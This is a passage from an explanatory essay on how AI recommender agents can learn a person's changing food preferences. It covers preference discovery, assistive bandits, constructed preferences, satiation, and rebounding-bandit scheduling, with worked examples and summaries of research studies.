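| Players who had tried every fruit | 15.9% | 50.2% |
| Players who had tried every fruit better than bread | 25.9% | 57.9% |
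| Points earned in the last round, as a share of the maximum | 90.7% | 95.4% |

Players changed their minds often at first and less often later. Three quarters of those with 20 rounds bought nothing new in the last five. Their choices looked settled by then, but many had never tried a fruit they would have preferred to bread. Players were less likely to have tried a fruit if it was rare or looked unattractive, and those with less to spend tried fewer fruits.

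Players also became too pessimistic about fruits they hadn't tried. They tended to buy a fruit if their guess was too high, which corrected the guess, but they didn't buy it if their guess was too low, so the error stayed. The starting guesses were right on average, but by round 20 the guesses for untried fruits were about 15 points too low. Someone who says she hates very hot food without having eaten any may be making the same kind of error. If so, a cook that asks her instead of serving her some will record the error as a fact about her taste.

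Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) present a later mathematical model in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*. They conclude that choices eventually stabilise but may not match a person's true preferences, because trying something new means giving up something else. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, also models a person who learns how much she likes a thing by consuming it. She faces a bandit problem even without a cook, and may accept a worse meal today to choose better tomorrow.

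Delaney and colleagues assigned the tastes in the game, so it can't show whether real people already have tastes to discover. If they do, the game shows how much they miss. Discovery was also easier in the game than at a real meal, because a single purchase revealed a fruit's exact value.

### How a person abandons the better dish

A dinner that is usually good can disappoint on the night she first tries it. Suppose her familiar dish pleases her half the time, and she knows this from long experience. A new dish would please her 80 per cent of the time, but she doesn't know that. She starts with an even guess, a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, Bayes' rule puts her estimate of the new dish's success rate at

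$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

which drops below one half as soon as the failures outnumber the successes. She then goes back to the familiar dish and, like the greedy cook that gave up on level 2, never returns to the better one.

Let $x$ be the probability that this happens at some point. With probability 0.2 the first dinner fails, and she gives up at once. With probability 0.8 it succeeds, which puts successes one ahead. For the failures to take the lead from there, they first have to draw level and then gain one more, and each of these steps has probability $x$. So

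$$x = 0.2 + 0.8x^2,$$

which has the solutions 1 and 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that everybody gives up, which can't be right for a dish that succeeds more often than it fails, because its lead tends to grow. The answer is therefore $0.2/0.8$, or one quarter.

One person in four abandons the better dish for good, most of them after a single bad dinner. Each then misses about 110 pleasing dinners a year. Their behaviour looks normal, because they tried something new, didn't like it and went back to what they knew.

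If something made her eat the new dish a few more times before judging it, she would make this mistake less often.

| Dinners of the new dish before she first decides | Probability that she abandons it for good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.5% |

Trying the new dish at five dinners instead of one gains her about 19 pleasing dinners over a year. If the dish pleased her only 20 per cent of the time, the extra trials would lose her about one. Somebody who knows this has a reason to be patient with new dishes, but most people don't do this calculation, and a cook could help them.

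### Helping someone who is still learning

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how an agent can help such a person. In each round, she asks the agent for an option based on her experience so far, and the agent serves either that option or a different one. She learns from the result, but the agent never sees whether she liked it.

If she already knew her taste but sometimes asked carelessly, the agent could serve whatever she had requested most often. Suppose she knows she prefers the new dish but asks for it only 60 per cent of the time. The agent soon has enough requests to tell which dish she prefers. By Chan and colleagues' formula, she misses fewer than 15 pleasing dinners in total, however many years the agent works for her.

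The same policy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. She asks for the new dish, gets it and is disappointed, so next time she asks for the familiar one. Each dish now has one request, and if the agent breaks the tie in favour of the latest request, it serves the familiar dish. She learns nothing about the new dish from that dinner, so she asks for the familiar one again. That puts the familiar dish ahead, and the agent keeps serving it while she keeps asking for it. In the example, this happens to at least one person in five. Chan and colleagues prove more generally that if a person always asks for whatever has the better average so far, then once she and the agent both settle on the option she already knows, neither ever leaves it.

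More data can't correct this error. After a year, the agent has hundreds of requests for the familiar dish, but nearly all reflect a judgement she formed after one dinner.

An agent can avoid the trap if it keeps serving every dish, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise serves her most frequent request. These trials keep improving her estimates of all the dishes. As long as she asks most often for the dish with the best average so far, her most frequent request will eventually be the dish she likes best, and the average loss per dinner falls to zero.

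Chan and colleagues also trained agents by trial and error to find out what good help looks like. In one version, the agent moved first in each round and could pick an option or let the simulated person pick. It learned a three-stage policy. At first it served all the options about equally often, so that she could estimate each one well. Then it let her choose and observed what she picked. For the remaining rounds it served the option that her choices suggested was best. An agent trained with a person who already knew her taste skipped the first stage, because she had nothing to learn from the early dinners.

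Unlike in ordinary exploration, the early dinners inform her, and the cook learns the result only later, when she changes what she asks for. The second stage can't start until she has had enough dinners to form an opinion.

### Poor learners who send clear signals

A person who is good at learning by herself isn't always the easiest to help. Someone who follows a simple rule called win-stay, lose-shift asks for the same dish again if it pleased her and for a different one if it didn't. She never learns anything lasting. With the two dishes above, she eats the new one at 71 per cent of her dinners, however long she goes on, and misses about 31 pleasing dinners a year.

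But the agent can get all the information it needs from her requests. After it serves a new dish, she asks for it again if she enjoyed it and for something else if she didn't. The agent can treat each request as a rating of the last dinner, keep the statistics that she doesn't keep, and use any standard bandit method to decide what to serve. Chan and colleagues prove that an agent can do as well with her as the best possible method that sees every reward directly.

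Their simulations had four options, each with an unknown chance of success, and lasted 50 rounds. The table shows how many successes the agent added or lost, compared with leaving the simulated person alone.

| How the person chooses | Agent knows how she learns | Agent assumes she already knows her taste | Agent assumes she is epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.1 | −4.0 | +2.1 |
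| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.8 | −2.0 | +0.9 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Noisy upper bounds | +2.4 | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| Gittins index | −0.7 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

The agent could add little for a person using the Gittins index, which is already close to the best anyone can do without help, and its imperfect training made the results slightly worse. With the agent's help, a person using win-stay, lose-shift had a regret of 3.5 successes, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided method. Across 12 ways of choosing, regret tended to be lower when the person's first five choices revealed more about which option was best (correlation −0.82).

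The third column of the table matters most for practice, because the usual response models assume that a person already knows her taste. In four cases out of five, an agent that assumed this about a learner did worse than no agent at all. Assuming that she was epsilon-greedy was safer, and helped every learner except one, who hardly needed help.

The win-stay, lose-shift result depends on the simulated person's request being only a signal, which leaves the agent free to serve something else. When Chan and colleagues let her eat what she chose, she lost most of the advantage, because a request made only to inform the agent then used up a dinner. A real diner who asks for korma and gets vindaloo for the third time may also stop asking honestly, or stop using the agent.

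Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) found a further difficulty in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, where they simulated a risk-averse person and an agent that treats her caution as a bias and corrects for it. When the riskier option was better, the correction raised her average total only from 82 to 84, which was not statistically significant. When the safer option was better, it lowered her total from 161 to 159. An agent that sees her avoid a dish has to judge whether she is wrong about it, and may misjudge this.

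All these people were simulated. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested 52 real people on a game with six slot machines and 30 pulls. Each player said which machine she wanted, saw an agent's suggestion, and then made the final choice. Playing alone, people had an average regret of 23 points, and the best agent had 22. Together they did better than either did alone.

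Players immediately switched to the suggested machine only about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once a game, but the suggestions affected which machines they picked later. How well an agent played alone poorly predicted how much it helped. Two agents that differed by one point when playing alone differed by six when paired with people. Slot machines have fixed odds, so players were learning about the world rather than about their own tastes. Still, a diner who ignores the cook's suggestion of level 3 tonight may order it next week, and a cook that counted only immediate acceptances would miss that effect.

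### Answers that start arbitrarily and stay consistent

In the assistive bandit, the person's taste exists from the start, and the agent has to help her find it. The evidence that people construct their preferences comes from experiments in which something irrelevant changes what they say they want.

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six such experiments. In the first, 55 business students saw six products that cost about 70 dollars on average. Each student wrote down whether she would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of her social security number, and then the most she would pay for it. A random draw could turn one of these answers into a real purchase. The table compares the 20% of students with the lowest numbers to the 20% with the highest.

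| Product | Average maximum price, lowest numbers | Average maximum price, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The amounts the students put on the products depended heavily on their social security numbers, which have nothing to do with how much they would enjoy a bottle of wine. But the students agreed about which product was better, with more than 95 per cent valuing the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

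Ariely and colleagues explain this with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would accept any price between 5 and 30 dollars as reasonable for the average wine. Someone asks whether she would pay 25. Her range doesn't settle the question, but she has to answer, and she says yes. From then on she treats that answer as a precedent. If the average wine is worth at least 25 dollars, the rare one must be worth more. Her later answers are consistent with one another, and an observer who saw only those would think she had known her values all along.

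The students were pricing things they hadn't tried, but in the second experiment, 132 people first listened to an unpleasant high-pitched tone for 30 seconds. Ariely and colleagues then asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others whether they would for 50 cents, and mentioned no price to the rest. In each of nine rounds, everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the tone for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. On average, the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents, the 10-cent group for 40, and the group given no price for 44. The difference persisted as people heard the tone again. The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the first price had much less influence when Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated this experiment in 2014.

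In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) compared the two accounts more directly in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* Each of 204 students owned the same lottery ticket, with a 95 per cent chance of £1 and a 5 per cent chance of £50, and could sell it in an auction with eight rounds. Before the first round, the students predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of price ranges. For half of them the list started with "£20 or more" and went down, and for the others it started at £1 to £2 and went up. The list contained no information about what the ticket was worth to anyone. If the students had tastes to discover, the market should have corrected their early mistakes,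 and prices in the two halves should have converged.

| | High list | Low list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price, round 1 | £10.19 | £6.90 | £3.29 |
| Average price, round 8 | £6.33 | £4.38 | £1.95 |

As a proportion, the gap hardly changed, with the high-list price 48 per cent above the other in round 1 and 45 per cent above it in round 8. The gap narrowed by about 40 per cent in pounds, but mostly because prices fell in both halves, so the narrowing is not clear evidence of partial discovery. Isoni and colleagues conclude that the students had underlying preferences of some kind, which irrelevant cues could still influence after repeated trading.

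However, the students learned the lottery outcomes only after the session ended, so during it they could learn from prices but not from winning or losing. A person who eats level 3 finds out within seconds how it feels, so eight dinners might correct a misleading first impression more than eight auctions did.

### Whether choosing changes liking

A cook that asks someone to choose between two dishes may change the preference it is trying to measure. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) had people choose between two job offers, and measured how much they valued features of the jobs before, during and after the decision. As people made up their minds, they came to value the features of the offer they eventually chose more and those of the other offer less.

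The classic experiment of this kind dates from 1956, when the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and rate them all again. Ratings of the chosen appliance rose and ratings of the rejected one fell. For half a century, psychologists usually explained this as people justifying their choices to themselves.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings would move apart even if choosing did not change people's preferences. Suppose a woman rates each of two dishes 6 out of 10. Ratings are noisy, so her true liking for each might be 5 or 7, with equal probability. She then chooses the dish she truly likes more, or picks at random if she likes them equally.

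| True liking for the two dishes | Probability | True liking for the chosen dish | True liking for the rejected dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 7 | 25% | 7 | 7 |
| One 7 and one 5 | 50% | 7 | 5 |
| Both 5 | 25% | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | 6.5 | 5.5 |

When she rates the dishes again, with fresh noise, the chosen one averages 6.5 and the other 5.5. The ratings have moved a point apart although her taste hasn't changed. Her choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings missed.

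Researchers can separate the two explanations with a second group, whose members rate everything twice before they choose. In this group, too, the second ratings favour the dish that people later pick, but the choice can't have caused that. Chen and Risen found this pattern. Only the extra change in ratings in the group that chose between its first and second ratings could be an effect of choosing.

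Another solution is to make the choice blind. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) had people choose between holiday destinations that they couldn't identify, so that their existing tastes couldn't guide them. Afterwards, people still rated a destination more highly if they had chosen it, but not if a computer had chosen it for them. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled the studies that controlled for Chen and Risen's objection and concluded that choosing does change preferences. The objection is still correct about the original experiments, which exaggerated the effect.

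How long such changes last is less clear. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) point out that if they lasted, each decision would constrain many later ones. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (Shen and Liu, 2016) cites one study in which the changes faded within minutes and another in which they persisted for years. A cook that asks for a choice every evening could keep renewing even a short-lived effect.

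Some preferences are also consistent only while the set of options stays the same. Suppose a woman is choosing between a good, expensive caterer and a cheap, mediocre one. Adding a third caterer that charges as much as the good one but cooks worse gives her no reason to change her mind, yet such a decoy makes people more likely to choose the good one. Amir and Levav (2008) argue that people who choose repeatedly with a decoy present become consistent without learning how much they value quality relative to price. They learn how to choose from that set of options, so their consistency doesn't carry over when the set changes.

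Shen and Liu found some contrary evidence. They had people choose from either a plain pair or a set with a decoy, then offered them a new set with a tempting compromise option in the middle. People who had picked the option the decoy favoured were less likely to switch to the compromise than people who had picked the same option from the pair. The decoy may have helped them work out what they cared about. If so, people can apply a preference to other choices even when it began with a trick of presentation.

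### What a settled answer is evidence for

The two accounts disagree about where preferences come from, but both imply that consistent responses don't prove that a preference existed before the trials or that it serves the person best. Delaney and colleagues' players became consistent partly because they had stopped trying new things. Ariely and colleagues' students were consistent because each answer had to fit the last. A woman who has ordered level 2 at 50 dinners may always have liked it best, may have had a bad experience with level 3 and never gone back, or may have said "medium" on the first evening because the menu listed it in the middle.

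The best reply is that experiments like these exaggerate how often people make up their preferences on the spot. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson's work, accepts that people often construct preferences, but suggests that many preferences outside the laboratory are inherent or stable. Researchers who want to show that people construct preferences tend to use unfamiliar products and questions that people have never had to answer. Someone who has eaten curry every week for 20 years isn't in that position. According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers hold an intermediate view, in which people construct preferences for things that are new to them and these become more stable with experience.

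The reply is stronger for the cook's problem than for pricing. In the experiments with products and sounds, the arbitrary part was mostly the conversion into money. The students knew which wine they would rather have, and people asked for more money to hear a longer sound. A cook that only has to find her favourite level doesn't need to know its dollar value. But those comparisons were easy, because almost everyone wants the better wine and the shorter noise. The choice between level 2 and level 3 is less obvious, and a newcomer to chilli might be as unsure about it as the students were about prices.

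An agent with many users can test whether the starting point matters. A sauce company could randomly start half of its new subscribers at level 1 and half at level 3, then compare their favourites after a few months. If both halves end with the same favourites, the first offer made no lasting difference. If they don't, the company still can't conclude that it created their tastes, because subscribers who were content with level 1 may never have tried level 3. To rule this out, it would have to make sure everyone had eaten each level several times before the comparison, and even then, long exposure to one level might have changed what they like.

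With only one diner, the cook can't give her two different first dinners, but it can vary things that shouldn't matter, such as a dish's name or the alternatives offered with it. If she picks level 2 whether the cook calls it "mild" or "hot", and whether the alternatives are milder or hotter, her preference at least doesn't depend on the label or the alternatives. The cook can also ask for her reasons. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI researchers too often treat preferences as basic, when people construct them from reasons and values, and that systems should learn the reasons and values instead. If she says that she likes some heat but wants to taste the fish, the cook can apply that to a dish she has never eaten, which it couldn't do with only a record of level 2 dinners. But she may have invented her reasons too, since people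 can justify an arbitrary choice as easily as a considered one.

A taste formed by the cook's first offers may still be a real taste, and if she now enjoys level 2, she loses nothing by having come to it that way. But whoever picks the first offers has some power over what she will want. The cook can't avoid having this power, because it has to serve something on the first evening. A restaurant, however, could start every newcomer on its most profitable curry and later point to years of consistent orders as proof that it was only giving people what they liked.

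## Boredom and recovery

A person with settled tastes can still get tired of her favourite dinner. Boredom, which psychologists call satiation, is a fall in enjoyment caused by recent repetition, and it reverses after a break. Suppose her ratings of the level 2 curry drop from 8 to 4 over a week. If she is bored, a fortnight without curry should bring the rating back to 8. If she has learned that it gives her heartburn, the break won't raise the rating. Or she may enjoy the curry as much as ever but be tired of rating it, and tap 4 to dismiss the question. In that case she would probably give a new dish a 4 as well.

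### How enjoyment falls and recovers

*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes how the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls came across this kind of boredom while recording from a cell in a monkey's hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps control eating. The cell responded to the sight of food and to a sweet taste, then stopped once the monkey had eaten its fill of the sweet food. But the monkey still wanted other foods, and the cell responded strongly again when Rolls pulled a peanut out of his pocket.

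Researchers call this sensory-specific satiety. *Desire over Time* (Redden, 2015) describes the usual test in people, citing Rolls and colleagues (1981). People taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they want to stop, then taste and rate them all again. Their liking falls most for the food they just ate. It also falls more than usual for foods that share its flavour, texture, shape or smell. The effect peaks within a couple of minutes, too soon for digestion to explain it, and has hardly faded an hour later.

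Boredom also affects how much people eat. At a four-course meal, people ate over 40 per cent more when the courses varied. A cook that judges its meals by how many plates are finished would therefore learn to vary the food, even if the diner was trying to eat less.

Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, sort the causes of declining enjoyment into three classes: feedback from the body, changes in perception, and reflection on what one has consumed. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*, describe the prevailing explanation for sensory-specific satiety as habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. But Redden lists several findings that point to memory and attention. People with amnesia show less satiation, and merely imagining eating a food can make it less appealing. People eating assorted jellybeans got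 bored more slowly when the labels named each flavour than when they just said "jellybean".

In another experiment, people looked at a beach photo for five minutes and then marked on a scale how often they had seen it. The researchers altered the scale for some of them to make their exposure seem high, and these people enjoyed the photo less the next time they saw it. So a cook that asks, "You've had curry four times this week. Are you tired of it?" may make the person more tired of curry.

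The cook also needs to know how quickly boredom passes, but there is less evidence on this. People who ate the same macaroni cheese once a week for five weeks showed no boredom, so a week seems to have been long enough for them to recover. But people who heard the chorus of their favourite song 20 times had apparently recovered little three weeks later. Researchers have restricted the variety in people's diets to see whether lasting boredom would help them lose weight, but the results were inconclusive, according to *Savoring Satiety* (2025).

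Galak, Kim and Redden (2022) found in *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline* that enjoyment of a repeated experience declines steadily for some people, drops soon after the start for others, and stays flat for others. A cook that plans for the average diner may therefore serve one person too much curry and another too little.

### Whether she can predict her own boredom

The cook could ask her how often she wants the curry. *Predicting a changing taste* (Kahneman and Snell, 1992) tested whether people can answer this kind of question. In two experiments, people predicted how their liking for something would change if they had it every day for a week. The researchers then gave it to them daily and measured the actual change. There was little or no correlation between the predicted and actual changes, so people who expected to get bored were hardly more likely to get bored than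 anyone else.

People could even be wrong about whether they would come to like something more or less. Redden reports that the people who ate yogurt, which was unfamiliar to them, expected to like it less by the end of the week but came to like it more. This fits the questionnaire results in *Intuitive hedonics*, where respondents expected people to get used to things in many situations but probably did not believe that exposure alone could make someone like a thing more.

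People planning ahead tend to choose too much variety. *Is variety the spice of life?* gives the example of a shopper who buys a week's worth of yogurt, mostly strawberry, her favourite, with some vanilla for a change, and has the vanilla left over at the end of the week. But people also tend to repeat a favourite too soon for their enjoyment to recover. If asked beforehand, they choose a massage without breaks, although they tire of it more slowly when it has breaks. If the cook asked her for a weekly menu on Sunday and also let her order each evening, it would probably get two different schedules, and she might enjoy a third more than either.

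### Fifty comics in half an hour

Leqi and colleagues tested whether people's average ratings of an option stay fixed during repeated trials. They recruited workers in the United States through an online platform. Of the 360 who finished, 316 answered enough attention checks correctly. Each read 50 comics and rated them from 1 to 9. The comics came from five series, about family life, office life, gags, conservative politics and liberal politics. The researchers chose comics because people can read them quickly and seldom have strong feelings about them beforehand.

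The main comparison used 78 of these people, who all read the same 50 comics, ten from each series. Forty of them cycled through the series, reading one comic from each before returning to the first. The other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If each series had a fixed average rating, both groups should have rated it about the same.

The table shows how many points higher the ratings were in rotation than in blocks. "Daily readers" are people who read comics every day outside the experiment, and "light readers" are everyone else.

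| Series | Everyone | Light readers | Daily readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.29 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| Gags | 0.13 | 0.64 | −0.56 |
| Conservative politics | 0.45 | 1.27 | −0.69 |
| Office | 0.05 | 0.55 | −0.65 |
| Liberal politics | 0.57 | 1.48 | −0.66 |

Across all participants, the differences for family comics and both kinds of political comics were statistically significant. Light readers preferred rotation for every series, while daily readers preferred blocks for every series. Leqi and colleagues conclude that preferences can change within half an hour, and mention boredom as one of many possible causes.

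Tiredness could also lower the ratings of a late series in the block order, even if nobody was bored with it. People read the last series only at the end of the session, when they were most tired, whereas the rotation spread every series across the whole session. But the early series would gain, because people read them while still fresh. If people tired at the same pace in both orders, and this affected all series equally, the gains and losses would cancel out in the average over the five series. Tiredness would then not explain why that average was 0.30 points higher in rotation.

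However, a gap of 0.30 could easily be due to chance. Some people rate more generously than others, and the ranges published for total scores imply that readers' average ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point. With about 40 people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.25. The paper's confidence intervals are narrower than this suggests because they treat ratings by the same person as independent.

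The result for light readers is more convincing than the one for daily readers. Light readers' average gap was 0.94 points, roughly three times what chance would typically produce in groups of 22 and 23. It also grew during the session, as expected if the block readers were getting bored. Among daily readers, the opposite gap of 0.59 was only about one and a half times the typical chance gap, and it stayed fairly constant. The 16 daily readers who got blocks may simply have been more generous raters. The agreement across all five series adds little evidence, since the same 16 people rated them all.

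Leqi and colleagues acknowledge that reading 50 comics in one sitting is unusual, and it may cause boredom that wouldn't arise if people read a few a day.

The other 238 people either chose the series for each comic themselves or had a standard bandit algorithm choose it. The researchers present this comparison as exploratory.

| Who or what chose the series | Average rating | Felt that the comics captured their preferences | Would rather choose for themselves |
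|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | 6.5 | 77% | 59% |
| Upper confidence bounds | 6.5 | 75% | 50% |
| The reader | 6.4 | 81% | 72% |
| Fixed rotation | 6.3 | 78% | 63% |
| Thompson sampling | 6.2 | 73% | 68% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 6.2 | 80% | 59% |
| Fixed blocks | 6.0 | 63% | 66% |

Readers in the explore-then-commit group (first row) gave the highest average rating, though the differences between groups are small enough to be chance. This is surprising because, as described in the paper, the method tried out the series for about six comics, then showed the best-rated one for the other 44. Any boredom this caused didn't noticeably outweigh the benefit of getting a series they liked. The block readers also got long runs, but mostly of series they hadn't favoured. They were less satisfied afterwards than people who had chosen for themselves, and no other group clearly differed in satisfaction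 from those who chose.

### Rotting, recharging and rebounding

To plan around boredom, an agent needs a model of how enjoyment falls and recovers. Computer scientists have built such models by extending the bandit problem in several ways.

In a rotting bandit, an option loses value each time the agent offers it, and never recovers. A murder mystery is like this for a reader who remembers who did it. Each option has a fixed list of falling values, so the agent collects the highest total by always offering the option whose next value is highest.

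In a recharging bandit, an option's value depends on how long ago the person last had it. Someone who ate curry every night would enjoy it less on the second night than on the first, but no less on the third than on the second, because the gap since the last curry would again be one night.

The rebounding bandit lets boredom build up over several servings and then fade. Four of the five researchers behind the comics experiment had proposed it two years earlier. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, give each option a boredom level $s_t$, which is zero until the first serving and then changes every evening:

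$$s_{t+1}=\gamma\,(s_t+u_t), \qquad \text{enjoyment on evening } t = b-\lambda s_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is 1 if the agent serves the dish on evening $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The base value $b$ is how much the person enjoys the dish when she isn't bored with it. The retention factor $\gamma$ is the share of boredom left after one night, and $\lambda$ is how much each unit of boredom lowers her enjoyment. The full model adds random noise to the boredom level.

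Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 4. Each time the cook serves the dish, the boredom level rises by 1, and the level halves overnight. The curry has a base value of 8, and the cook serves it five nights in a row.

| Night | Boredom with the curry | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.9375 | 4.25 |

On the sixth night, the cook makes noodles at heat level 1, which have a base value of 6.5. She rates them 6.5, while the curry has averaged 5.55. The cook concludes that she prefers the noodles, and perhaps that she prefers milder food, although she likes the curry better whenever she is equally fresh to both. Collecting more ratings this way makes the error worse, because the curry's average falls towards 4 if the cook keeps serving it every night.

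### A schedule instead of a favourite

Under this model, her enjoyment of the curry depends on how long she waits between servings. If she eats it every $n$th night, her boredom before each serving settles at $1/(2^n-1)$, so the curry has no single average rating for the cook to discover.

| How often she eats the curry | Enjoyment of each serving in the long run |
|---|---|
| Every night | 4.0 |
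| Every second night | 6.7 |
| Every third night | 7.4 |
| Once a week | 8.0 |

The cook should therefore look for the best schedule rather than the best dish. If it alternates the two dishes, her enjoyment settles at 6.7 for the curry and 5.2 for the noodles, an average of 5.9 a night. That is 1.9 points higher than if it served curry every night, even though every second dinner is the worse dish. Alternating is also the best of all menus that repeat within five nights.

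The cook has so far measured its regret against always serving the best option. But curry every night gives her only 4 points a dinner, so a cook that alternated dishes would have negative regret. Leqi and colleagues recommend comparing the agent with the best plan that adapts to her changing preferences instead.

The calculation assumes that eating noodles does not make her bored with curry. Liu and colleagues point out that someone tired of one pizzeria would probably avoid another one too. If a serving of each dish caused half as much boredom with the other dish as with itself, alternating would give 4.6 points a night instead of 5.9. If that share were above about 72 per cent, she would be better off eating curry every night. Levels 1 and 2 of the same curry differ mainly in heat, so alternating between them may do little to relieve her boredom. She may need a different dish at the heat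 she likes.

### Planning the menu

The cook could avoid planning by serving whatever she would enjoy most that night. Letting her order each evening would be much the same if she knows how she feels. This greedy policy works well with curry and noodles. It ends up serving curry three nights out of five and gives her 5.88 points a night, compared with 5.92 for strict alternation.

But it can also fail badly. Suppose the only alternative to the curry is a plain soup with a base value of 3.9. Even when she is as bored with curry as she can get, she enjoys it slightly more than the soup, so a greedy cook serves curry every night and her enjoyment falls towards 4. By then, one night of soup would lower her enjoyment by 0.1 points that evening. The next curry would give her 6 points instead of 4, the one after that 5, and so on, for a total gain of about 4 points. Serving the soup every third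 night would raise her average to 4.9. She would never order the soup herself, because on any given evening she would enjoy the curry more.

Planning just two dinners at a time fixes most of this. After a long run of curry, the cook compares serving curry twice, worth a total of 8 points, with serving soup and then curry, worth 9.9. Over time it settles into serving soup every fourth night, averaging 4.8 points per dinner.

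Finding the best menu for a longer period takes much more computing. Five dishes can fill 30 evenings in about $9\times10^{20}$ ways, and how much she enjoys the last dish depends on all the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues used commercial optimisation software that doesn't have to check every menu, but it still took 1,610 seconds (about 27 minutes) to plan 30 rounds with five options whose values they already knew. Planning up to 15 rounds at a time took no more than 2 seconds and gave almost as much total enjoyment.

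They also prove a limit on how much such short plans can lose. With the cook's values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, the loss is at most 8 points per plan. A cook that planned a week at a time would make 53 plans in a year and could lose up to 424 points, or more than one a night. This guarantee is weak, so the main reason to trust short plans is that they did well in the simulation.

Planning can be harder still when the agent offers a menu and the person chooses from it. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) study people whose past choices affect what they choose next. They show that if this influence can take any form, finding the best self-sustaining mix of choices is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. They get better results by assuming, among other things, that people generally like an item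 more as it becomes familiar, which is the opposite of boredom.

### Learning how fast she gets bored

So far the cook has known her base values and how quickly she gets bored. To learn them, the method of Liu and colleagues, called Explore-Estimate-Plan, serves each dish many times in a row. The curry ratings of 8, 6, 5, 4.5 and 4.25 are below the first one by

$$0,\quad 2,\quad 3,\quad 3.5,\quad 3.75.$$

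Each number is half the one before it, plus 2, so $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\gamma\lambda = 2$, which gives $\lambda = 4$. When boredom varies randomly, the cook fits a straight line to the pairs of consecutive numbers, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ dinners. The cook serves the dishes in unbroken runs because the relation between one rating and the next depends on the number of nights between them. The researchers note that other statistical methods could handle uneven gaps, but that proving how many dinners those methods would need is difficult.

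Learning this way means deliberately boring the diner. A cook hired for 90 dinners would spend about 20 of them exploring, serving ten dinners of curry and then ten of noodles. The diner would get 81 points of enjoyment from these 20 dinners, compared with 122 if the cook alternated the dishes from the start.

For $K$ dishes and $T$ dinners, the method's regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{K}\,T^{2/3}\log T$. This is close to the rate for explore-then-commit when averages are fixed, and worse than the roughly $\sqrt{T}$ that upper confidence bounds achieve in that simpler problem. The regret here is also a more lenient measure, because it compares the cook with the best possible menu for each planning period, given how bored the diner already is when that period begins. If the cook has spoiled the curry for her by serving it ten times, the best menu also starts with her tired of curry, so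 the comparison leaves out part of the harm.

The method also assumes that her first rating of a dish exactly equals its base value. If her ratings of a dish vary by 2 points between evenings even when she isn't bored, as in the earlier examples, that variation is as large as the drop from the first curry to the second. A low first rating on a bad evening would also distort every later comparison with it. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data that followed their own model, so it isn't clear how well it would work with a real diner.

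Liu and colleagues prove that if all the dishes have the same base value and the same boredom factors, and boredom doesn't vary randomly, the greedy policy is optimal and serves them in rotation. The cook then doesn't have to learn how fast she gets bored. It only needs to know that the dishes are alike in these respects. If it has seven such dishes at the heat she likes, it serves each once a week, and with the values used here she would lose only about 0.03 points a dinner to boredom.

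## Adaptation and tastes changed by exposure

A fortnight without curry cures boredom, but some changes in a person's responses outlast any break. One is hedonic adaptation, in which the response to something that stays the same drifts back to its usual level. Her first dinners at level 2 were exciting, but six months later the same dish tastes mild and she rates it like any other meal. Liking can also grow with exposure. Level 3 used to hurt, but after enough dinners she looks forward to it. Her ratings may also change because she uses the scale differently, even though her enjoyment hasn't changed. This is called scale drift. After a few superb restaurant meals, she gives a 7 only to better dinners than she used to.

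Suppose she once rated level 2 a 7 and level 3 a 5.

| What happened | Level 2 now | Level 3 now | Which she would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 came to taste mild | 5 | 6 | Level 3 |
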